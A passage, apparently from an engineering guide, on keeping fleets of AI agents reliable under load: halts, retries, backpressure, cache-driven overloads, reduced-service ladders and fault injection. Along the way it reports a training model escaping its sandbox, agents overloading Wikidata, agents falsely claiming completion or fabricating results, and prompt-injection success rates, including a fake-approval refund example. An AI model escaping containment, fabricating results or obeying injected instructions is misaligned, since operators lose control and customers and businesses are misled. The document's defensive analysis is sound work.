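|---|---|
| 35 seconds | About $490 |
| 15 minutes | $12,500 |
| 2.5 hours | $125,000 |
| 1 day | $1.2 million |

The 35 seconds cover only the last of the three delays. In September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a model in training reached the internet from its sandbox, a closed test environment. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the model's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Cost wasn't the danger in this case, but at $50,000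 an hour, the time from the first successful query to the shutdown would have cost about $135,000.

Operators can only find such faults in advance by testing the halt. Two days before the incident, California's governor signed an executive order directing state officials to work toward a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. The same precaution makes sense for a company's own agents. A test should also cover what the agents have started, because refusing model output doesn't shut down rented servers like those in the DN42 case.

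An operator may have to decide whether to halt a fleet of agents before knowing if an alarm is real. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is, a real fault would cost $50,000 an hour, and checking takes half an hour. Letting the agents run during the check has an expected cost of 0.2 × $25,000, or $5,000. If stopping the fleet for half an hour would cost less than that, including the cost of unfinished work, the operator should halt it before checking.

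Restarting the fleet also requires a half-open state. The operator can start one agent, confirm that it completes a task, and then start the others in small groups. If they all resume at once, their first calls will reach the same services at the same time.

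## Many agents sharing a limited service

An agent that stays within its own budget can still help overload a service that other agents use. Suppose the company now runs forty invoice agents, which all query the same accounting database and share one allowance from the model provider. When the database slows down, each agent reasonably retries after a timeout, but together the retries add load when the database can least handle it.

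### How retries multiply

Retries at several layers multiply. If the model, the host and the tool's database library each try three times while the database is down, one lookup becomes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests.

The multiplication is hard to notice in normal operation. Suppose each attempt fails independently with probability p. The lowest layer then makes 1 + p + p² attempts on average and gives up with probability p³. The average number of attempts follows the same formula at the higher layers, with p replaced by p³ at the next layer and by p⁹ at the top layer.

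| Attempts that fail | Average requests per lookup |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 27 |

In an overload, the failures aren't independent either. The extra requests raise the failure rate, which leads to more retries.

A retry budget limits retries to a fixed share of traffic, such as the 10% that Google's clients allow. The host can implement one with a single counter that gains a tenth of a credit for each first attempt and loses one credit for each retry. If all three layers had such a budget, the worst case would be about 1.1³, or 1.33 requests per lookup instead of 27. All forty agents should share the counter, because forty separate counters that each start with a few credits would still allow a burst. The host should also count a reworded call to a tool that has just failed as a retry.

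### Waiting before a retry

The wait before a retry matters as much as the number of retries. As a formula, the doubling delay with jitter in *HiveMind* is

d_k = min(d_max, d_base · 2^k + U(0, d_base))

where U is the jitter. With a base of one second, and k = 0 for the first retry, the first five waits are 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 4 to 5, 8 to 9 and 16 to 17 seconds.

This formula doesn't spread the retries much. Forty agents that fail together all make their first retry within a second of each other, and by the fifth retry they are at most five seconds apart. If each wait were instead a random time between zero and the full delay, the fifth wait alone could spread them over 16 seconds. The formula also applies the maximum after adding the random part, so once the doubling reaches d_max, every agent waits the same time. The limited spread matters less in *HiveMind* itself, because all retries pass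 through one gate that limits how many calls are in progress.

A service can also specify the wait. Web services often reject excess requests with a "too many requests" error, sometimes with a Retry-After header that gives a time. *HiveMind* uses that time instead of its own formula. It also reads the provider's count of remaining requests and pauses agents when the count is nearly zero. But if forty agents are all told to wait 30 seconds, they will retry together, so the host should add a random delay to each agent's wait.

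Callers should respect a "slow down" reply because only the service's operator can see the total load, and other people depend on the service too. Ordinary software can comply simply by waiting, but an agent's model may look for another route, such as downloading a site's web pages after the site's query service refuses a request. That may put an even heavier load on the same servers. The host should therefore apply the wait to every agent and every tool that reaches the service.

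### Backpressure with numbers

Backpressure can slow callers down before their requests start to fail. *HiveMind* does this by adjusting c, the number of calls allowed at once:

- If the average response time is at or below the target, c becomes min(C_max, c + α).
- If the response time is above the target, or a call fails, c becomes max(C_min, c × β).

Both α and β are 0.5 by default. This method, additive increase and multiplicative decrease, comes from TCP, the protocol that controls how fast computers send most data over the internet. With the default settings for OpenAI's models, a target of 2 seconds and a maximum of 10 calls, the limit could develop like this:

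| Event | New limit |
|---|---|
| Start | 8.0 |
| Average response of 1.6 seconds | 8.5 |
| Average response of 1.8 seconds | 9.0 |
| Average response of 2.7 seconds | 4.5 |
| Average response of 1.5 seconds | 5.0 |
| A call fails | 2.5 |

The limit falls quickly and rises slowly because a limit that is too high slows down every agent's calls, while one that is slightly too low only wastes a little capacity.

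The rule also tends to divide a service fairly between callers that don't communicate. Suppose two hosts, with limits of 8 and 2, share a service that can handle ten calls at once. When the service slows down, they halve their limits to 4 and 1. Both limits then rise by the same amount until they total ten again, at 6.5 and 3.5. After the next cut and recovery, they are at 5.75 and 4.25. The gap halves each time, provided both hosts notice the slowdown.

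### What HiveMind's tests show

*HiveMind* grew out of an incident on April 15, 2026. Its developers started 11 Claude Code agents at once with a shared account key and network proxy. Three agents failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. The developers conclude that starting the agents five seconds apart would have kept all 11 running, but they don't report trying it.

They then tested the scheduler with simulated agents and a simulated model provider that imposed rate limits and, in some scenarios, returned random errors. With five agents, nothing failed. With 10 to 50 agents, between 72% and 100% failed without the scheduler and between 0% and 18% failed with it. To find out which parts mattered, the developers switched some of them off in the scenario based on the original incident:

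| Protection | Agents that failed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Only admission control | 9 |
| Everything except retries | 7 |
| Everything except backpressure | 1 |
| Everything except admission control | 0 |
| Everything | 0 here, 2 in the main test |

Admission control here means a cap on the number of calls in progress. With this cap alone, 81.8% of the agents failed, one more agent than with no protection. A cap doesn't help an agent whose call has already hit a rate limit or lost its connection.

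Retries were important in the simulation partly because the developers built it so that each agent died at the first error it couldn't recover from. They didn't test agents that each retry on their own, which would be the natural comparison for a central scheduler. The simulation was also harsher than the real incident, in which 8 of the 11 agents survived. On two real model servers that queue excess requests, every agent finished with or without the scheduler. The results are good evidence that agents need retries, but they don't show how much coordination helps.

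### An overload that outlasts its cause

Backing off helps only if the service recovers once the load falls. In a metastable failure, the overload sustains itself after the surge that caused it has ended. Retries are a known cause of such failures. Lu, Zhou and colleagues found another cause in servers that run models for agents (*When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, 2026).

A model server first processes a call's input and then generates the reply. With prompt caching, it has to process only the new part of the input. Lu and colleagues replayed 216 recorded runs of coding agents on a server with two GPUs. Half of the calls had more than 25,600 input tokens, and 98% of all input tokens were repeated from the previous call.

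New sessions, each a complete agent run, arrived at an average of 3.3 per minute. The researchers doubled this rate for ten minutes and then returned it to normal. For the next hour, the server didn't recover:

| | Normal operation | After the surge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of input found in the cache | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Median wait for the first token of a reply | 0.2 seconds | About 60 seconds |
| Useful sessions per hour | 138 | 17 |

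A session counted as useful if it took at most four times its normal duration and generated nearly all of its tokens fast enough. The server still completed 80% as many calls as without the surge, so anyone watching only the number of calls would have greatly underestimated the damage. After a smaller surge of one-third, the server recovered within twenty minutes.

The failure sustains itself through a loop:

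1. The surge adds sessions. Each needs its context in the cache, even while it waits for a tool.
2. The cache runs out of room, and the server discards contexts that agents will soon need. The share of input found in the cache falls sharply once the open sessions' contexts total about twice the cache's capacity.
3. The server has to process the discarded text again, which slows down every call.
4. Sessions take longer to finish while new ones keep arriving, so the number of open sessions grows and the cache comes under more pressure.

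Under Little's law, the average number of open sessions equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average duration. The experiment began with 42 open sessions, which at 3.3 arrivals per minute implies an average duration of about 13 minutes. If every session takes three times as long and the arrival rate stays the same, 126 will be open. Sessions that arrived after the surge took between 1.8 and 6.1 times as long as they would have without it.

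The usual metrics gave little warning. Before the surge, the server was using only a twelfth of its capacity for processing input, and its queues and memory use also looked healthy. But that spare capacity depended on the cache. If the share of input held in the cache falls from 95% to 27%, the share the server has to process rises from 5% to 73%. That is nearly fifteen times as much, and the server had capacity for only twelve times as much. Common measures of memory use can also miss sessions that are waiting for a tool, because those sessions have no call in progress. An operator could get an earlier warning by comparing the total context of all open sessions with the size of the cache.

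Lu and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether the leftover sessions were the cause. They added short sessions at four times the base rate for ten minutes. Afterward, about 110 sessions were open, 65 of them from the surge. When they ended those 65, normal service returned within two minutes. In a matching run they let the 65 finish, which took up to 25 minutes. By then the ordinary sessions had piled up too, and their number kept growing after the last surge session had finished.

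An operator who doesn't want to end sessions may have to cut new arrivals far below normal. In one set of simulations, a server that could normally handle up to 12 sessions per minute was receiving 6 when a surge quadrupled the load. After the surge, the server recovered in none of the three runs with 2.4 arrivals per minute and in all three with 1.2, a fifth of its earlier load. Adding cache also helps but is expensive. In another simulation, a second layer of cache 40 times the size of the first roughly doubled the load at which the server could recover after traffic doubled.

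### How BASIN limits sessions

Ending the leftover sessions restores service quickly but throws away their work. Lu and colleagues built a scheduler, BASIN, that limits how many sessions start. When a session makes its first call, BASIN uses the task description and the prompt length to predict the largest context the session will reach. The session may start if the predictions for all open sessions fit within a budget based on the cache size. Otherwise it waits, which does little harm because it has no context in the cache yet. Once a session starts, BASIN lets it finish.

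BASIN ranks sessions by

priority = arrival time + predicted context / 30 tokens per second

and the lowest value goes first. A session with a predicted context of 30,000 tokens has 1,000 seconds added to its arrival time, and one with 90,000 tokens has 3,000 seconds added. The small session can therefore arrive up to 33 minutes after the large one and still go first, but later small sessions can't overtake. BASIN also uses idle memory from the part of the server that generates replies as extra cache. It refuses work only when arrivals exceed the server's capacity over a long period and the first session in line has waited 15 minutes.

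The researchers tested a simpler prototype on real GPUs that ranks sessions by arrival time. In four surge tests, the prototype produced 2.35 to 3.59 times as many useful sessions as a server with no scheduler, and 1.20 to 1.70 times as many as Continuum, the strongest competing scheduler. It gave almost no improvement on a different server where generating replies was the bottleneck.

The full version of BASIN has run only in simulation. During simulated surges of three to six times the normal load, it completed at least 95% of sessions and refused at most 2.2%. A server without it completed 32% to 48%. BASIN also recovered a simulated server that was already trapped. Recovery took 103 to 128 minutes, much longer than recovery by ending the leftover sessions, but 99.9% of sessions finished.

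### Choosing what to refuse

A simple way to shed load is to cap the number of calls in progress. With agents, this can make things worse, because the server may discard an agent's context while its next call waits. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, instead limit how many agents are active and pause whole agents between steps. CONCUR allows two more agents when less than 20% of the cache is in use. It halves the number when more than 50% is in use and the server finds less than 20% of the input there. With 256 agents running the model Qwen3-32B, the whole batch took this many seconds:

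| GPUs | No limit | Fixed cap on calls | CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,480 | 2,049 | 362 |
| 4 | 2,213 | 1,089 | 757 |
| 2 | 2,527 | 1,383 | 846 |

CONCUR was the fastest in every case, but it is sensitive to its settings. Lowering the first threshold from 20% to 10% raised the time on eight GPUs from 362 to 2,894 seconds, which is almost twice as long as with no limit. It also reduces the number of agents only after the cache starts failing. Lu and colleagues found that CONCUR produced about half as many useful sessions as BASIN in a simulated surge, although CONCUR's developers designed it for a fixed batch of agents, not a steady stream of new ones.

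A company that rents its model can't see the provider's cache, but it can estimate how expensive each request will be. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling the Unschedulable*, compared four rules for delaying or refusing requests to a simulated provider under heavy load. Their measure was the number of requests per second that finished before their deadlines. These are the results for a mix of mostly shorter requests:

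| Rule | Finished on time, per second | Refused | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the longest first | 4.3 | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| Treat all but short requests alike, mildly | 1.4 | 0 | 26.6 |
| Treat all but short requests alike, harshly | 3.9 | 17.0 | 9.8 |
| Spare the longest and refuse the next longest | 1.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The mild rule refused no requests but did badly because it only moved the overload into a queue. Refusing the longest requests gave about the same output as the harsh rule, with far fewer refusals. When most requests were long, the harsh rule did slightly better (2.0 against 1.7), but the results varied too much between runs for either difference to mean much.

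The measure favors refusing long requests because it counts a one-line answer and a long report equally. The study also treats each request separately. If a host applied the same rule to agents and counted context toward the size of each request, it would tend to refuse the agents that had been working longest. BASIN avoids this by fixing a session's priority at its first call.

Serving short requests first can also leave long ones waiting. Yuan and colleagues compared this approach with taking requests in order of arrival and with alternating between short and long ones. In each case, 90% of requests finished within these times:

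| Order | Short requests | Long requests |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 10.3 seconds | 48.5 seconds |
| Short first | 7.5 seconds | 104.6 seconds |
| Alternating | 7.0 seconds | 56.9 seconds |

Alternating was better than serving short requests first for both groups.

*TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for agents that share a machine's memory. It normally runs small actions first, but gradually reserves memory for the oldest large action so that small ones can't use it. On a machine with 8 GB of memory, it completed a batch of scientific tasks in 7.9 minutes. Without any control, the batch took 43.4 minutes, largely because agents ran out of memory or timed out and had to start again. Reserving each agent's peak memory for its whole life was safe but slow. A batch of coding tasks took 105.6 minutes that way and 21.3 minutes with TenonAgent.

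### Should an agent near completion go first?

*HiveMind* leaves prioritizing nearly finished agents to future work. The reason to prioritize them is that ending an agent wastes its work. If an agent has spent $4 and needs $1 more, ending it means paying $5 later to redo the task, while a new agent that has to wait loses only time. Finishing the old agent also frees its memory and completes anything it may have left half done, such as a canceled payment without a replacement.

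This argument is much weaker if the host can pause an agent without losing its work. The $4 is then spent either way, and the host should compare only what each agent still needs. However, a paused agent may lose its place in the cache.

Another objection is that new agents may wait a very long time. Lu and colleagues estimate how long a queue takes to clear as

queue length / (completion rate − arrival rate)

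If 60 sessions are waiting and the service completes 10 per minute, the queue clears in an hour when 9 more arrive per minute, but takes five hours when 9.8 arrive. In tests on real GPUs, two schedulers that protected running sessions made new ones wait a median of 26 to 39 minutes on one set of tasks.

It's also hard to tell which agents are almost finished. *CURA* found that agents often claim to have finished when they haven't, and an agent stuck in a loop can look almost done because it has been running for a long time. If the host gave priority to the oldest agents, it would serve the stuck ones first.

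The host can avoid most of this difficulty by favoring agents that have started over those that haven't, as BASIN does, without guessing which are closest to finishing. Each agent still needs a budget and a check for loops, so that a stuck one can't keep its place forever. If the host can verify milestones, such as 38 of 40 invoices settled, it can reasonably use them to break ties.

### Strain on services outside the company

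Agents often call services that someone else runs. GitHub, where developers store and share code, reported nine incidents of degraded performance in May (GitHub, 2026). It attributed the rapid growth of its traffic largely to AI-assisted and agentic development. This shows that agent traffic is now large enough to affect how a major service plans its capacity, though it doesn't prove that agents caused any particular incident.

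Wikimedia, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, has described a partial outage of its Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone search its database of facts. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to the outage. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), the agents sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers supplied data more than 20 hours old.

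Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) notes that Wikimedia only "believes" OpenAI operated the agents, and says only that the traffic "may have contributed" to the outage. Wikimedia published its findings in October, about five months after the outage. A service can't easily ask an operator to slow down if it doesn't know who the operator is.

A spending limit wouldn't have prevented this kind of strain, because Wikidata queries are free. The host has to count requests to each outside service, apply one limit to all of its agents together, and identify itself so the service's staff know whom to contact. At one query per second for the whole fleet, 100,000 queries would take almost 28 hours, which would give the staff time to object.

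## Planned reductions in service

Refusing some tasks protects an overloaded service, but the customers who submitted them get nothing. A company can often give everyone a reduced service instead. To do this predictably, it needs a few reduced modes that its engineers have designed and tested before an overload. Engineers at Microsoft's search engine Bing introduced such modes after an incident in which search results were worse for hours even though every service protected itself.

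### When each service protects only itself

*HiLO* (Risvik, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which a new feature increased the number of calls to a service that runs models for several parts of Bing. The feature had passed its tests, but only with a fraction of normal traffic. After the full release, a surge of less than ten minutes pushed the service past its capacity in one datacenter. The service cut back its own work and stayed available, but the software that depended on it kept sending requests, which led to delays and errors elsewhere.

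Bing's main measure of relevance fell by 1.11 points, more than twice the 0.5-point loss that Microsoft now allows. The share of repeated queries that got identical results fell from about 90% to 63% and took over four hours to recover. Relevance continued to fluctuate for two days, until engineers reduced the extra calls.

Each service's owners had planned what it would drop, but nobody had planned for several services cutting back at once. Twelve services with three levels of operation each can combine in 531,441 ways, far too many to test.

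### Six tested states

HiLO, the system Microsoft built in response, allows only six combinations for web search. It calls them product states and numbers them from L0, which is normal service, to L5. Each state sets a level for every participating service. HiLO selects a state as follows:

1. Each service reports a load factor, a number that rises as the service gets closer to overload. The service's owners base it on whatever runs out first, such as processor time or room in a queue.
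2. Every two minutes, HiLO combines these numbers and selects one state for each product area, such as web search or image search.
3. Each service applies the level that HiLO assigns or the one its own rules require, whichever is more restrictive. If HiLO fails, the service's own rules still protect it.
4. When the load falls, HiLO returns toward L0, with an adjustable delay to prevent rapid switching.

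Before a state goes live, engineers test it on copied traffic and then on 0.5% to 5% of users. These tests help them find reductions that do little harm to quality. For one ranking model, the L5 settings cut the number of calls by about 29% and simplify the model, lowering relevance by 0.1 to 0.25 points. Skipping the model would lower relevance by far more than 0.5 points.

In January 2026, HiLO managed nine traffic surges. The worst loss was 0.425 points, when traffic reached 2.38 times the datacenter's usual peak. It isn't clear how much of the improvement since the incident is due to HiLO. In two planned tests at about twice the usual peak, relevance fell by only 0.05 and 0.02 points without HiLO, and didn't fall at all with it. But more queries returned no results without HiLO.

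Relevance figures also don't reflect all of the harm. Even at L1, a measure of how often users saw very recent content fell by 11%, and people on mobile devices reworded their searches 3.5% more often. A shortage of model capacity once forced several datacenters into reduced states every day for over two weeks, but it went unnoticed because relevance figures stayed good. Microsoft now tracks how often, how deeply and for how long it reduces service.

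### A ladder for a refund agent

Suppose a retailer's agent handles refund requests. It looks up the order, the delivery record, past refunds and the return policy, and can then issue a refund of up to $500. Its reduced modes could form a ladder like this:

| Level | Change | Saves | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One lookup at a time instead of four | Simultaneous calls to shared services | Longer waits and more timeouts |
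| 2 | A summary in place of older messages | Input tokens | The loss of a detail, such as an earlier partial refund |
| 3 | A cheaper model | Money and scarce model capacity | More mistakes, and possibly less resistance to manipulation |
| 4 | Drafts for staff to approve, instead of refunds | Calls to the payment system | A queue for staff, who may approve without reading |
| 5 | Read-only answers about orders and policy | Long investigations and staff time | Unpaid refunds, and customers who write again |
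| 6 | Handover to a person or a request form | Nearly all model use | Long waits, and customers who have to repeat themselves |

The first level spreads the same work over a longer time. If each lookup takes five seconds, running the four one at a time takes 20 seconds instead of five. The second level reduces the work. At the context sizes used earlier, a run of 20 calls reads 460,000 input tokens. If the host replaces the history with a 2,000-token summary after ten calls, the total falls to about 304,000, including the call that writes the summary.

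Drafts save little computing because the agent still has to investigate each case. Their main benefit is that a mistake doesn't immediately cost the retailer money, so the retailer may need them as soon as it switches to a cheaper model.

At level 5, many replies need no model. *Web World Models* (2025) describes applications in which a model normally writes new content. These applications switch to stored content when time is short and to fixed templates as a last resort. Ordinary code enforces the rules, so the application keeps working without the model. The retailer could also answer "Where is my parcel?" without a model.

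An agent can also return partial results. When some subtasks fail, *EffGen* combines the results of the others and lists the failures. The refund agent could report that it confirmed the delivery but couldn't check past refunds. The host should then block the refund, since the customer may already have received one.

The host should select the service level using a load factor that it calculates itself. It could divide the current waiting time by its target, divide hourly spending by its budget, and use the larger result. If the wait is 45 seconds against a target of 30, and spending is $36 against a budget of $40, the load factor is 1.5. The host could move down a level when the factor stays above 1 and move back up only when it falls below 0.7.

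The ladder doesn't suit every shortage. If the payment system is down, a cheaper model won't help, so the host should go straight to drafts. Drafts and handovers make things worse when the retailer is short of staff, because both need staff time.

### Keeping a usable answer at every moment

An anytime algorithm has a usable answer whenever someone interrupts it, and the answer improves with more time. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in the late 1980s. For example, an algorithm can approximate the square root of 2 by starting with the range from 1 to 2 and repeatedly keeping the half that contains the root. After k steps, the midpoint of the range is within 1/2^(k+1) of the root, so ten steps give an error of less than 0.0005.

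A reasoning model normally has no answer ready when it is stopped partway through its reasoning, so the host needs tokens in reserve to get one. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tests models by stopping them partway and inserting text that marks the interruption. The model then writes some more reasoning and an answer.

The host can avoid this by asking for a complete answer several times, with a larger budget each time. Suppose it allows 2,000 tokens for a rough decision on a refund, then 4,000, then 8,000. If an interruption comes just before the third attempt ends, at nearly 14,000 tokens, the host still has the answer from the 4,000-token attempt. When the budget doubles each time, the last completed attempt always accounts for more than a quarter of the tokens spent so far.

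To work as an anytime algorithm, the agent also needs the host to store its best answer outside its context, and a check that stops a worse answer from replacing it. The refund agent could start with "refer to staff", then give "eligible if the delivery record confirms the damage", and end with "refund $84". Each version is usable because it is clear about what remains unverified. This works for decisions and drafts, but not for procedures such as payments, which are not usable when half finished. The agent should therefore finish deciding before it starts to act.

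### What a cheaper model loses

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured what happens when a cheaper model takes over a coding task partway through. They used 500 tasks and two pairs of models, Claude Opus 4.7 with Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol with Luna. These are averages over seven switching points, for the tasks that lasted long enough to reach them:

| | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
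|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model throughout | 75.8% | $0.85 | 85.8% | $0.47 |
| Cheaper model throughout | 54.6% | $0.41 | 63.6% | $0.05 |
| Switch, with the full history | 65.6% | $0.51 | 81.0% | $0.41 |
| Switch, with the stronger model's summary | 66.8% | $0.52 | 79.8% | $0.43 |
| Switch, with only the edited files | 60.9% | $0.59 | 75.4% | $0.43 |

The cheaper model did better when it could see the stronger model's work, and a summary of that work helped about as much as the full history, so the stronger model should write one before the switch. With the GPT models, switching partway through a task saved only 13%, while using the cheaper model from the start saved almost 90%. A host that needs large savings has to get them by starting new tasks on the cheaper model.

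The losses may be greater for refunds, because customers often mention important facts late. When instructions arrived over several turns, switching to the cheaper Claude model kept only 31% of the stronger model's advantage, compared with 50% on the coding tasks.

Switching back to the stronger model after an overload is also expensive. When Opus took over from Haiku with the full history, it solved 69.2% of the tasks at $1.61 each. Opus alone solved 79.2% of the same tasks at $0.72 each. Abandoning Haiku's work and starting again with Opus cost $0.90. These results suggest reserving the stronger model for new tasks, or using it to restart tasks in which the agent has so far only read records.

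The stronger model may also leave the weaker one's misconduct in place. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), frontier models passed 97% of safety tasks they started themselves, but 81% when they took over from a weaker model that had already done something wrong, such as writing a false record.

A cheaper model may also be easier to manipulate. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads, such as a customer's message claiming that a manager has approved the refund. Anthropic (2026) reports that on one benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 7.1% of cases against Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. On another test, Haiku did about as well as Anthropic's most advanced models.

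Price isn't a reliable guide to this weakness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that more capable Claude models resisted attacks better, but that a model's family mattered more than its capability. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. The retailer therefore has to test the substitute it plans to use. It should also repeat its tests of any safety instructions in the prompt, because *NetInjectBench* (2026) found that such instructions worked much better with some models than with others.

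The host has to record every substitution, since reviewers may not be able to spot one from the text. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a classifier identified 87% of Haiku's replies as not coming from Sonnet, a stronger Claude model, when Haiku wrote the whole conversation, but only 54% when Haiku had taken over from Sonnet. Without a record, staff who find a batch of bad refunds can't easily tell which other decisions to recheck.

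### Safety checks that look optional

Safety checks are tempting to cut under load because they take time and usually change nothing. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) shows how a tight step limit can make checks look like the problem. In its tests, an agent deleted old entries in a simulated computer system, with or without four written safeguards such as asking the owner first. With a limit of three steps, the agent completed 30% of its harmless tasks with the safeguards and all of them without. With a limit of four steps, the safeguards did not reduce task completion.

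Overlapping checks are especially easy to cut because removing one may have no visible effect. In one experiment, an automated process deleted three safeguards against using other people's passwords. The original model still misused passwords in only 2.5% of risky test runs. With the same instructions, a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, misused them in 57.5%.

The experiment concerned agents that edit their own instructions. Qwen3-30B was an extreme substitute that could solve only about 5% of the ordinary tasks, and two stronger models misused passwords in at most 5% of runs. Still, a host that drops checks and switches models at the same time makes the same two changes as the experiment.

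*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) found that agents still completed their task in 78% of the cases where a fault had led them to work with less protection, so success rates may not reveal the loss of protection.

The retailer should budget for an action and its check together. If too little of the budget is left to run the fraud check, the host should not let the agent issue the refund and should switch it to drafts instead. The host should also run the check itself. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) found that checks in the host's code kept working whichever model wrote the answer.

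### Which permissions should shrink

A cheaper model should lose the permissions for actions that depend on its judgment and are hard to reverse. For the refund agent, these include issuing large refunds, changing the account that receives a refund and making exceptions to the return policy. It can keep the permissions to look up the current customer's order, write drafts and hand cases over to staff. No level should grant a permission that the level above it lacks.

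Suppose attackers have the success rates in Anthropic's first test and always ask for the maximum refund. With a limit of $500, the expected loss per attacker is $5 with the stronger model and $35.50 with the cheaper one. To bring the loss back to $5, the retailer would have to lower the limit to about $70. This is a rough estimate because benchmark rates don't carry over directly to refunds, so the retailer should use results from its own tests. If the two models do equally well in those tests, the limit can stay where it is.

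Lower limits mean that an honest customer who is owed $200 has to wait for a person. That delay is usually better than paying a fraudulent refund, because the retailer can still pay the honest customer in full later but may never recover money lost to fraud. If heavy traffic switches the agent to an easily manipulated model with full permissions, an attacker who can generate that traffic can also choose when the switch happens.

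### Do fallback modes work when needed?

Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues against using a different mechanism when the normal one fails. Around 2001, Amazon's shopping site began to show delivery times for each product. Each web server got them from a local cache and queried the main database if the cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The web servers overwhelmed the database, and the whole site went down. Warehouses worldwide used the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would only have lost the delivery times.

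Amazon objects to fallback code in general because it rarely runs, so its faults stay hidden until an emergency. It is also hard to test, because a realistic test may require many machines to fail at once. If the fallback were as good as the normal method, the company would use it all the time. Amazon therefore prefers to make the normal method more reliable, or to send data in advance to the machines that need it.

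DoorDash, the delivery company, recommends fallbacks because retries and spare servers don't help when the connection to a service is down. AWS's *Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* also recommends reduced modes, such as queuing customers' changes while the main database is unavailable.

Amazon accepts that some systems need a fallback and advises running it in production as often as possible. Bing comes close to this, with 16 planned capacity tests and the nine surges in January 2026, or 25 events in 31 days. Such frequent use is feasible with six states but wouldn't be with half a million combinations.

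The retailer could do the same with its ladder. If it receives 1,000 requests a day and handles 1% of them at each reduced level, each level gets ten a day. If a level handles 300 requests over 30 days without a serious error, the retailer can be about 95% confident that the level's true rate of serious errors is below 1%.

Small samples can't show what happens when every agent changes level at once. Bing's feature passed its tests at partial traffic, and Amazon's fallback failed only when all the web servers used it together. A cheaper model with a low rate limit could fail the same way, so the retailer also needs to move the whole fleet to each level occasionally, when enough staff are available to handle the drafts.

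## How agents behave when tools fail and resources run low

Error messages and budget figures enter an agent's context as text, so the agent may read about its quota and then change its plan, whereas a web server works normally until something blocks it. The agent could switch to a method that uses fewer resources, rush the work, give up, or report a result it never obtained. Its choice depends partly on the model and partly on how the problem appears in its context.

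### Explicit errors and wrong values

Researchers study these reactions with fault injection, deliberately breaking a tool's reply and recording what the agent does next. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o this way on short tasks such as booking flights and closing support tickets. When 15% to 20% of tool calls failed, a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and a more elaborate one that wrote reflections on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. Rate limits did the most damage because some agents abandoned the task instead of trying again. The evidence for this is thin, though, since agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and 79 of 80 with timeouts. Both models are also well behind current ones.

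In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared faults that produce an error message with faults that don't. The study covered 1,920 runs of 24 tasks by six models. These were the reasoning and ordinary versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Some runs had no fault. The others had a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a reply that looked normal but contained a wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

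Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked correctly, so the 58.8% is considerably higher than the rate at which they spotted wrong values.

The reasoning versions flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary ones and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but the two recovered about equally often. Kraishan counted only what agents wrote, so a fault that a model detected but didn't mention would count as missed.

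Kraishan measured recovery by checking whether the simulated system ended in the same state as in a run without a fault. Even two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. With a missing tool the figure fell to 39.9%, but with each of the other faults, including wrong values, it stayed at about 60%. However, this measure misses errors that don't change the system's state. If the invoice agent reads a wrong total and reports it to the finance department, the accounting database stays correct and the run counts as a recovery.

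The study also found that, after a fault, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs, depending on the fault. They did so with identical arguments in less than 2% of runs. A detector that looks only for identical calls misses repeats with changed arguments, though some of the repetition may have been useful work.

### Answers built on incomplete data

An agent that misses a fault may report a false result. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often this happens by comparing final answers with known correct ones. They ran four models on 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

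Over 2,100 runs, the results by model were:

| Model | False result | Reported failure or gave no answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Haiku gave correct results about equally often, but Haiku gave false results more than three times as often. A company that compared only success rates would miss this difference.

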